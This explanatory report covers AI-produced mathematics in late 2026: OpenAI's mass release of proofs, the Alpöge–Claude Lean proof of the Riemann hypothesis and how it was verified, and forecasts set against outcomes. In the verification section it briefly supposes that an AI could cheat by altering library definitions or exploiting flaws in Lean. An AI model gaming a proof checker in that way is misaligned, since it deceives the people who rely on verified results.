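OpenAI published the results on October 6, a week after the recommendations. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, many of which had more than one manuscript. The company said it had produced most results by giving a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The figure measures computation, so the model may have taken more or less than three hours. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converted this computation to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

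| | Navier–Stokes, September | Typical result, October |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 in the successful group | One |
| Prompts | Several rounds, with ideas from other groups | One |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | Very roughly 1 to 20 million |
| Computing cost | Several million dollars | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

The Navier–Stokes agents used an average of 13 million tokens each, which is within the range for a single October result. The September effort therefore used about as much computation as 10,000 October attempts at one problem, but its agents could share what they found. OpenAI didn't report how the model would have done on Navier–Stokes without that sharing, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped.

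OpenAI followed only part of the group's advice. It estimated the computation used, gave the number of problems attempted and promised to fund workshops on the results. But it put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, saying it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives. Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also rejected the request to stop, arguing that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists. It said it was working to release the model.

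### No zeros beyond 7/8

The best-known result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for prime numbers. The August result had shown that at least 67.2% of them, in the limit, lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2, but the others could still have been almost anywhere in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1.

The new proof shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Zeros in the strip are symmetric about the critical line, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either. These two bands make up a quarter of the strip. Before this, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at each edge that narrowed with height, so they couldn't exclude them from any band of fixed width.

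The width matters because a zero with real part *β* adds a correction of about *x*^*β* to the estimated number of primes below *x*. If *β* can be arbitrarily close to 1, the correction can be almost as large as *x* itself. If *β* is at most 7/8, the error is at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the new limit on the error is around 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10^40.

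The proof also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are divided among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … and 3, 7, 11, 15, …. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros extremely close to 1 that would have meant some of these sequences contain unusually few primes. Number theorists had spent decades working around the possibility that such zeros existed.

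Mathematicians call this kind of result the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University considered it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

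The 199-page proof contributes a new sieve, a technique for picking out numbers with particular properties, and makes two existing methods of comparison work together, but it introduces no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of those ideas came from Dunn and Radziwiłł. Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

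The formal version is unusually easy to trust because its statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, and because someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. But the result is a poor example of what one prompt can do, because OpenAI said it hadn't come from the standard procedure. It presumably took much more than three hours' worth of computation.

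### The Unique Games Conjecture

The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other.

Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, and counting goes in a circle, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The rules *b* = *a* + 1, *c* = *b* + 1 and *a* = *c* + 1 can all hold, for example with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. If the last rule is *a* = *c* + 2 instead, the three rules together require *a* = *a* + 4, which is the same as *a* = *a* + 1. That is impossible, so at most two of the three rules can hold.

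If a solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You guess the value of one variable, follow the rules to get the others, and try another value if you reach a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when no solution satisfies every rule. Suppose we know that either 99% of a puzzle's rules can hold at once or no more than 1% can. According to the conjecture, even deciding which is true is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

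The model proved this with a reduction, a quick procedure that turns one kind of problem into another. It starts with 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from the release, gives the exact guarantee. If the conditions are compatible, the resulting puzzle has a solution that satisfies at least a share 1 − *ε* of its rules. If they aren't, no solution satisfies more than a share *δ*. *ε* and *δ* are fixed in advance and can be as small as one likes. So anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could also solve 3SAT quickly.

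Computer scientists cared about the conjecture because it would explain why nobody had improved certain approximation methods. One such method is for Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but an algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The model proved that guaranteeing any higher percentage is also NP-hard.

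It did the same for Vertex Cover, in which the aim is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has a chosen point at one end or both. A crude method is to pick any link that isn't covered yet, choose both of its ends, and repeat. The best solution must include at least one end of each link picked, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum. Guaranteeing, say, 1.99 times the minimum turns out to be NP-hard. The proofs for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover don't depend on the one for Unique Games, so an error there wouldn't affect them.

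The catalogue covers a broad range of problems. One paper reduces the work needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices to about *n*^2.25 steps, so doubling *n* makes the job take about 4.8 times as long, compared with 8 times for the method taught in school. Another shows that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always have different colours. Seven are enough, so the minimum is now known to be six or seven. A third shows how the first player can win in 21 moves in a version of noughts and crosses where that player tries to complete a snake-shaped piece on a large board.

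Most of the 372 results prove general theorems, and only 78 (21%) are counterexamples. This answers a reservation Gowers and Andrew Blumberg had about the unit-distance and Jacobian results, that a machine might be good at finding clever examples without being able to prove general theorems.

### What the success rate counts

OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 372/4,000, or 9.3%. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that the 372 include results that make substantial progress on a problem without resolving it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted. (Quanta Magazine counts 377 results instead of 372, which changes these percentages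 very little.)

Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. That rate can't be for the same list and the same standard of success, because 45% of 4,000 is 1,800, nearly five times the number of results released. If it refers to the "more than 100" problems announced on September 21, the model would have attempted a little over 220 problems by then. A short list of problems that people consider promising will produce a higher rate than a list of 4,000, so the drop from 45% to 9.3% doesn't mean that the model got worse or that the first number was false.

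The chance that the model will solve a problem a mathematician brings to it depends on how that problem compares with those on OpenAI's list, so neither number measures that chance. The results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. That is 18%, twice the overall rate. Perhaps OpenAI put more effort into famous problems, or perhaps a problem's importance has little to do with how hard it is for a model. The ranking may also be unreliable.

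Earlier in the year, Google DeepMind's teams had solved 0.6% and then 2.5% of the Erdős problems they tried. The lists are too different for an exact comparison, but 5.9% on mostly better-known problems is clearly a large advance.

The number of attempts also gives a better idea of the cost. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, at $100 to $1,000 each, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. This estimate is very rough and leaves out training, the special effort on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and checking. Even so, the whole release may have cost less to compute than the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

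### Withdrawals, repairs and missing Lean proofs

Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level. If each case involved one manuscript, OpenAI had withdrawn or corrected 2.4% of the papers in four days. The share with errors is at least that high and probably higher, since specialists could have read only a small part of the release by then.

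At that time, about 156 of the 372 results (42%) had a complete formal proof in Lean. OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the other results could have issues. Nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the theorems in the papers. OpenAI kept adding Lean code, but for about 13% of the results Buzzard later looked at, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

An error in one paper can also affect others, because the model used some of its new results to prove more. The clearest case is a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The new paper extends that result to solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other papers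 from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a related question in number theory. Nobody had confirmed either paper by October 10. If either is wrong, the proof has a gap, even if all of its own steps are correct.

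## The Riemann hypothesis and the proofs around it, November and December 2026

OpenAI's October proof had confined the important zeros of the zeta function to real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. Forty-five days later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof that they all have real part 1/2, which is the Riemann hypothesis. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

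### What the proof establishes

The proof immediately gives a much tighter limit on the error in prime counts than October's result did. It also turns many results that assumed the hypothesis into theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, refers to hundreds of such results, and Maier refers to thousands.

One consequence is Robin's inequality: for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n*, including *n* itself, add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × log log *n*. At 5,040 the divisors add up to 19,344, just over the limit of 19,237. At 10,080 they add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that Robin's inequality is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. Volunteers combined an existing Lean proof of that equivalence with Alpöge's code, so Robin's inequality now has a formal proof too.

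Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are used to count primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 3. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a quarter of primes have each ending. The theorem implies that, among the primes up to *x*, the count for each ending differs from a quarter of the total by at most roughly the square root of *x*.

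Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of functions, including those attached to elliptic curves. The proof doesn't cover these. Alpöge expects the method to reach further with more time.

### How Alpöge and Claude found it

The work took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a timeline in Alpöge's note that runs from October 6, the day of OpenAI's big release, to November 16. The release prompted the work because Alpöge recognized, in one of OpenAI's arguments about Siegel zeros, a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had invented for a different problem.

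Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system, where a version of the Riemann hypothesis was proved decades ago. It uses a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a zero ten times over, as 3 is for (*x* − 3)^10, there can be at most ten solutions. The number of times a zero is counted is called its multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions.

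The usual test for multiplicity is to differentiate. Both (*x* − 3)² and its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), are zero at 3, so the multiplicity there is at least two. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so nobody knew how to get multiplicity in the problem about ordinary primes.

Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into one belonging to another group. Each lift in the chain stands in for one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed about √*X* lifts, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand.

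Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he doesn't know some of the theory used in the later steps well, and he can't yet explain the whole argument.

It is unclear how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thought Alpöge may have been better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but couldn't tell how much of this was due to skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. Persiflage first compared him to someone taking a book off a library shelf, then agreed with a critic that this made him sound too passive, and concluded, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." A fair test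 would give the same model to other number theorists, but nobody has reported one.

Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Its first theorem apparently begins with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. According to Maier, the length surprised Thomas Bloom more than the claim itself did.

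Others have started writing a version of the proof that people can read. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, that covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two simpler estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers can get the outline of the argument from the guide, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

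### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through the same questions before certifying the result on November 21.

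The formal statement, which takes only two lines of Lean, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns it a value there.

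Compiling the code mainly required a large enough computer. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. The proof's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out a crude form of cheating, secretly changing the library's definition of the zeta function. Volunteers repeated the build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same exported proof.

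Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement, which settled the third question. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects as the same.

The remaining step was to check the proof's validity, the step that had failed to catch July's false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files one at a time. The outside checker nanoda accepted the complete exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency, accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. The version of con-leche that shipped with Lean couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used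 a newer version.

Claude wrote both the proof and con-leche, the checker, which it wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Anyone uncomfortable with Claude having written both can rely on nanoda and lean4lean, two older checkers that also accepted the proof. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner had also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. This version, con-ron, accepted the proof too, and de Moura explains that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect it.

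The certification came before all the checks had finished. According to Maier, on the morning of November 22 Lean's kernel was still checking the full exported proof, and Buzzard was waiting for the official comparison tool to finish. These runs take many hours on a proof of this size. Sutherland nevertheless told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

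Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks from Alpöge's original archive. He compiled everything, listed the axioms, replayed each file through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. He found no errors and published his scripts so others can repeat the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. (A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.) The shorter proof made the slow checks practical. Rubinstein ran the official comparison tool in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof. Because the theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, this also removed the remaining doubt about the unfinished runs.

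On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) bet in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would stand. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could still exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false. But he knew of no AI result with a Lean proof that had needed retracting, while several AI results without a Lean proof had failed.

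### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Two formalizations from earlier in the autumn show that proofs of this size had become possible, though in both cases people had already found the mathematics. Anthropic's September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The company says dozens of AI agents wrote it under one researcher's direction. When Buzzard tried to compile the code, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena.

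Axiom Math's formalization, announced on October 26, deals with the classification of finite simple groups, which can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime can't be factored. For example, the five rotations of a regular pentagon form a simple group, while the six rotations of a regular hexagon break down into a group of two and a group of three. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

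The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished the formal version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Finding these errors is useful in itself, because very few people can have read the whole proof.

The agents in these two projects had an existing argument to follow, though they had to repair parts of it. Alpöge and Claude had to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and formalize it in about six weeks.

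### Masullo's handwork

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a second proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a draft by Alessandro Masullo called *The Music of the Primes*. In his *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil described the work as "all human, with no AI" and wrote that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, had been studying it for months. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything.

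The draft has 940 pages and took about 12 years, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, said the mathematics was complete and only the writing remained. But he also said the manuscript was not fit to submit or circulate, and that he knew it contained many errors.

About eight hours after the draft's release, mathematicians who had used AI to read it reported problems. One key calculation may be wrong, and one inference doesn't follow. More fundamentally, the part that should reach the final conclusion contains only placeholders and neither states nor proves the central theorem. Conrad said a major revision was under way. As of November 25, the research program had produced a long draft but not yet a proof.

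Persiflage doubts that Masullo's argument will become a proof, partly because rumors of very ambitious claims by Masullo had circulated since about 2017. This is weak evidence, as Persiflage, who has never met Masullo, more or less admits. Persiflage also gives little weight to the AI reports of serious errors, since ChatGPT often objects strongly to mistakes that are easy to fix. The missing final part is a stronger reason for doubt. If Masullo can supply it, his argument would still be valuable as a different proof, and perhaps one that people can follow.

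### Five results in two days, and one more

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, a few hours apart, that VP and VNP are different. The question concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a 2 by 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 10 by 10 table, each formula has 3,628,800 terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes about *n*³ steps for an *n* by *n* table, but the fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps.

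In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two new lower bounds. Anthropic's is exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. With *c* = 1, Anthropic's bound is about *n*^2.4 when *n* is a million and *n*^6.1 when *n* is 10^100. The exponent grows slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

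Both proofs came with Lean code and, as far as Aaronson could tell, used similar techniques. Neither follows Geometric Complexity Theory, a long-running program to answer a closely related question with much more advanced mathematics.

On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, given the price of each possible link. Their algorithm always finishes in time proportional to the network's size. Earlier methods either relied on random choices or took longer by a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The practical gain is therefore small, but the question had been open for decades. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

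OpenAI released three more results on November 24. One settles how many operations it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method for *n* samples had taken about *n* log *n* operations, and OpenAI's October release had improved on this very slightly. The new method takes about *n*√(log *n*), with a proof that no method can do better if it only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. These figures leave out constant factors, which will determine whether the new method is ever faster in practice.

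The other two concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. For example, a bakery might need to decide how much bread and cake to make from a fixed amount of flour and oven time. The known efficient methods could need more steps if a price changed from 3 to 3.14159, because their running time depended on the number of digits. OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and limits, however many digits there are.

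The possible plans in such a problem form a many-sided shape, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method walks along the edges from corner to corner. On a cube, a route of at most three edges connects any two corners. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that the shortest route stays reasonably short on every such shape, even in thousands of dimensions. OpenAI's model disproved it, and the proof was checked in Lean. On some shapes, then, the simplex method can't be fast from every starting corner, however it chooses its edges. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, called these the two big open problems in the field.

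Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem on December 2. If you rotate a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Similarly, every linear transformation of ordinary three-dimensional space maps some line through the origin into itself. The question was whether every linear transformation of a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions also maps a line or some larger subspace, short of the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed a transformation for which no such subspace exists, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checkers. The paper is five pages long, while the prose version of a proof from twelve days earlier filled 250,000 pages.

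### How much people guided the work

People gave the most guidance on the two formalizations, where staff directed the agents and the agents followed published proofs. The Riemann proof had the next most guidance. Alpöge spent weeks steering Claude towards a particular analogy, and he could judge which of Claude's ideas were promising until the argument moved into areas he knew less well.

People contributed much less to the spanning-tree algorithm. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified these ideas. Their account is unusually credible because academics seldom have a reason to play down their own part in a major result. Anthropic likewise credits an internal model with finding the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which its researchers then confirmed.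 But a company has a reason to emphasize what its model did alone.

OpenAI describes its Fourier and optimization results as the work of AI. It is not clear how much staff at either company steered the models on those problems, or on VP and VNP.

### P versus NP and what else remains open

P versus NP was still open at the start of December. It is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but nobody knows a method for solving every sudoku that stays fast as the grids get larger. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, which would mean P and NP are different.

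The proof that VP and VNP differ is encouraging, because researchers had long regarded that problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. But the proof applies only to methods that add and multiply. A computer program can also inspect individual digits and choose what to do next, so a proof about P and NP has to rule out many more fast methods.

Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ had fallen from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long problems such as 3SAT must take to solve. He raised it to 96% after the VP result. His view of when a proof might come changed far more, and the day after that post he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that one was not far off.

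Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P and NP differ but sees no good approach to proving it. In December he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Betting markets were closer to Aaronson's view. Mowshowitz reports that the odds of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thought 5% had been too low but considered the rise an overreaction.

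Fortnow's point about the missing approach would have been a strong argument a year earlier, but it is weaker now. In August, neither James Maynard nor Anthropic saw a way from the latest result on the zeta function to the Riemann hypothesis, yet a proof by another route appeared in November. However, that proof was modeled on Stepanov's method, and nobody has pointed to a solved problem that could serve as a model for P versus NP.

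The new results also leave problems open. Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent is still far below the 2^*n* steps of the best known method, and the Riemann hypothesis for the larger families of *L*-functions is still unproved. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, was also unproved when Buzzard wrote about it in mid-November. A proof of it would be harder to certify than Alpöge's, because Mathlib lacks many of the necessary definitions. The formal statement alone depended on more than 10,000 lines of new code, which people would have to check before a Lean proof could settle the conjecture.

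## Forecasts against outcomes, and how to measure the pace

Since at least 2021, AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than most forecasters expected. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for 2025.

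Many of the later forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, one of the panellists, compares many forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

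| What was forecast | When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score in June 2022 | 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2022 | Christiano: under 8%; Yudkowsky: over 16% | Gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3%; experts: 8.6% | The same |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | December 2024 | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
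| A Millennium problem solved by Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Hassabis: within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI solved one after 20 months |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | Median in a public survey: 40% | 40.7% |
| AI writes a paper worthy of a top journal by 2030 | March 2025 | Litt: under 25%, judging by the odds he offered | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | August to September 2025 | LEAP experts: 20.4%; superforecasters: 20.5% | AI proofs in September and November 2026 |
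| The same, by the end of 2027 | 2025 | Todd: 7% | The same |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 2025 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Another Millennium problem in 2026 | LEAP's 13th survey | Superforecasters: 10% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

### The bet on IMO gold

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their bet in early 2022, after a long argument about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected smooth progress. He hadn't found AlphaGo or GPT-3 very surprising, and he thought a gold medal by 2025 would be a rare surprise. He explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had raised his estimate from below 4% to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% but said he would need to look into it more. He seems to have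 relied less on any particular trend than on doubt that anyone could rule out such a result years ahead.

Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* limited their bet to an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits. Yudkowsky won, but one bet at these odds is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. He had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result is one bit of evidence in his favour. If no AI had reached gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or 0.13 bits. Christiano would have had to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

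Christiano still did better than the superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an FRI report, covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The superforecasters gave IMO gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, compared with Christiano's 8%. Their skill didn't help them much with AI, but across all 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from climate change to nuclear war, they were about as accurate as the subject experts.

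Just before the contest, gold was no longer a remote possibility. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general models could already solve two of the six problems on the US olympiad. The bet therefore mainly tests what people could foresee in 2022.

### A Millennium problem, and the small print

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes LEAP survey responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025, just after the gold-medal scores. On the Millennium problems question, experts and superforecasters both gave a chance of about 20% by 2030. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%.

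Those figures look poor after two AI proofs in 2026, partly because of how the question defined "solved". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, pointed out that a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had said so. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI.

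Mayland therefore put the probability for 2027 at only 2%, and he will probably be right. A proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, and another seven-year wait would last until 2033. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reported that the prizes for the new proofs were still unclaimed as of December 3, 2026. A forecaster could score well on the LEAP question by predicting Clay's procedures correctly while being wrong about AI.

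The detailed terms of the forecasting questions can't explain every underestimate. Todd's survey figure of 2054, from more than 1,000 AI researchers, is so far off that a two-year wait would make little difference. When LEAP's 13th survey asked whether another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026, the superforecasters put the chance at 10%. The Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

People who bet on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less sceptical but disagreed. One market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, stood at 55% for 2025 to 2029. Another on practically the same question stood at 31%.

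### Who erred most, and why

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would take six months took six to 18 months. Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year was one of the best on record.

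Careful forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. Mayland observed that the Millennium problems had been around for about 100 years on average and that people had solved one of the seven, which is one solution in about 700 problem-years. Over five years, the other six would add 30 problem-years, which gives about a 4% chance of another solution. But this rate describes human mathematicians, and there was no reason for it to apply to a new kind of solver. Mayland raised his own estimate for 2030 to 40%, mostly because Demis Hassabis had said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from a solution.

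AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also admits to misreading benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On the Millennium question, he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

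Daniel Litt had also bet on that gap. In March 2025 he offered 3-to-1 odds against AI producing, by 2030, work on the level of the year's best papers at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, more than three years before the deadline.

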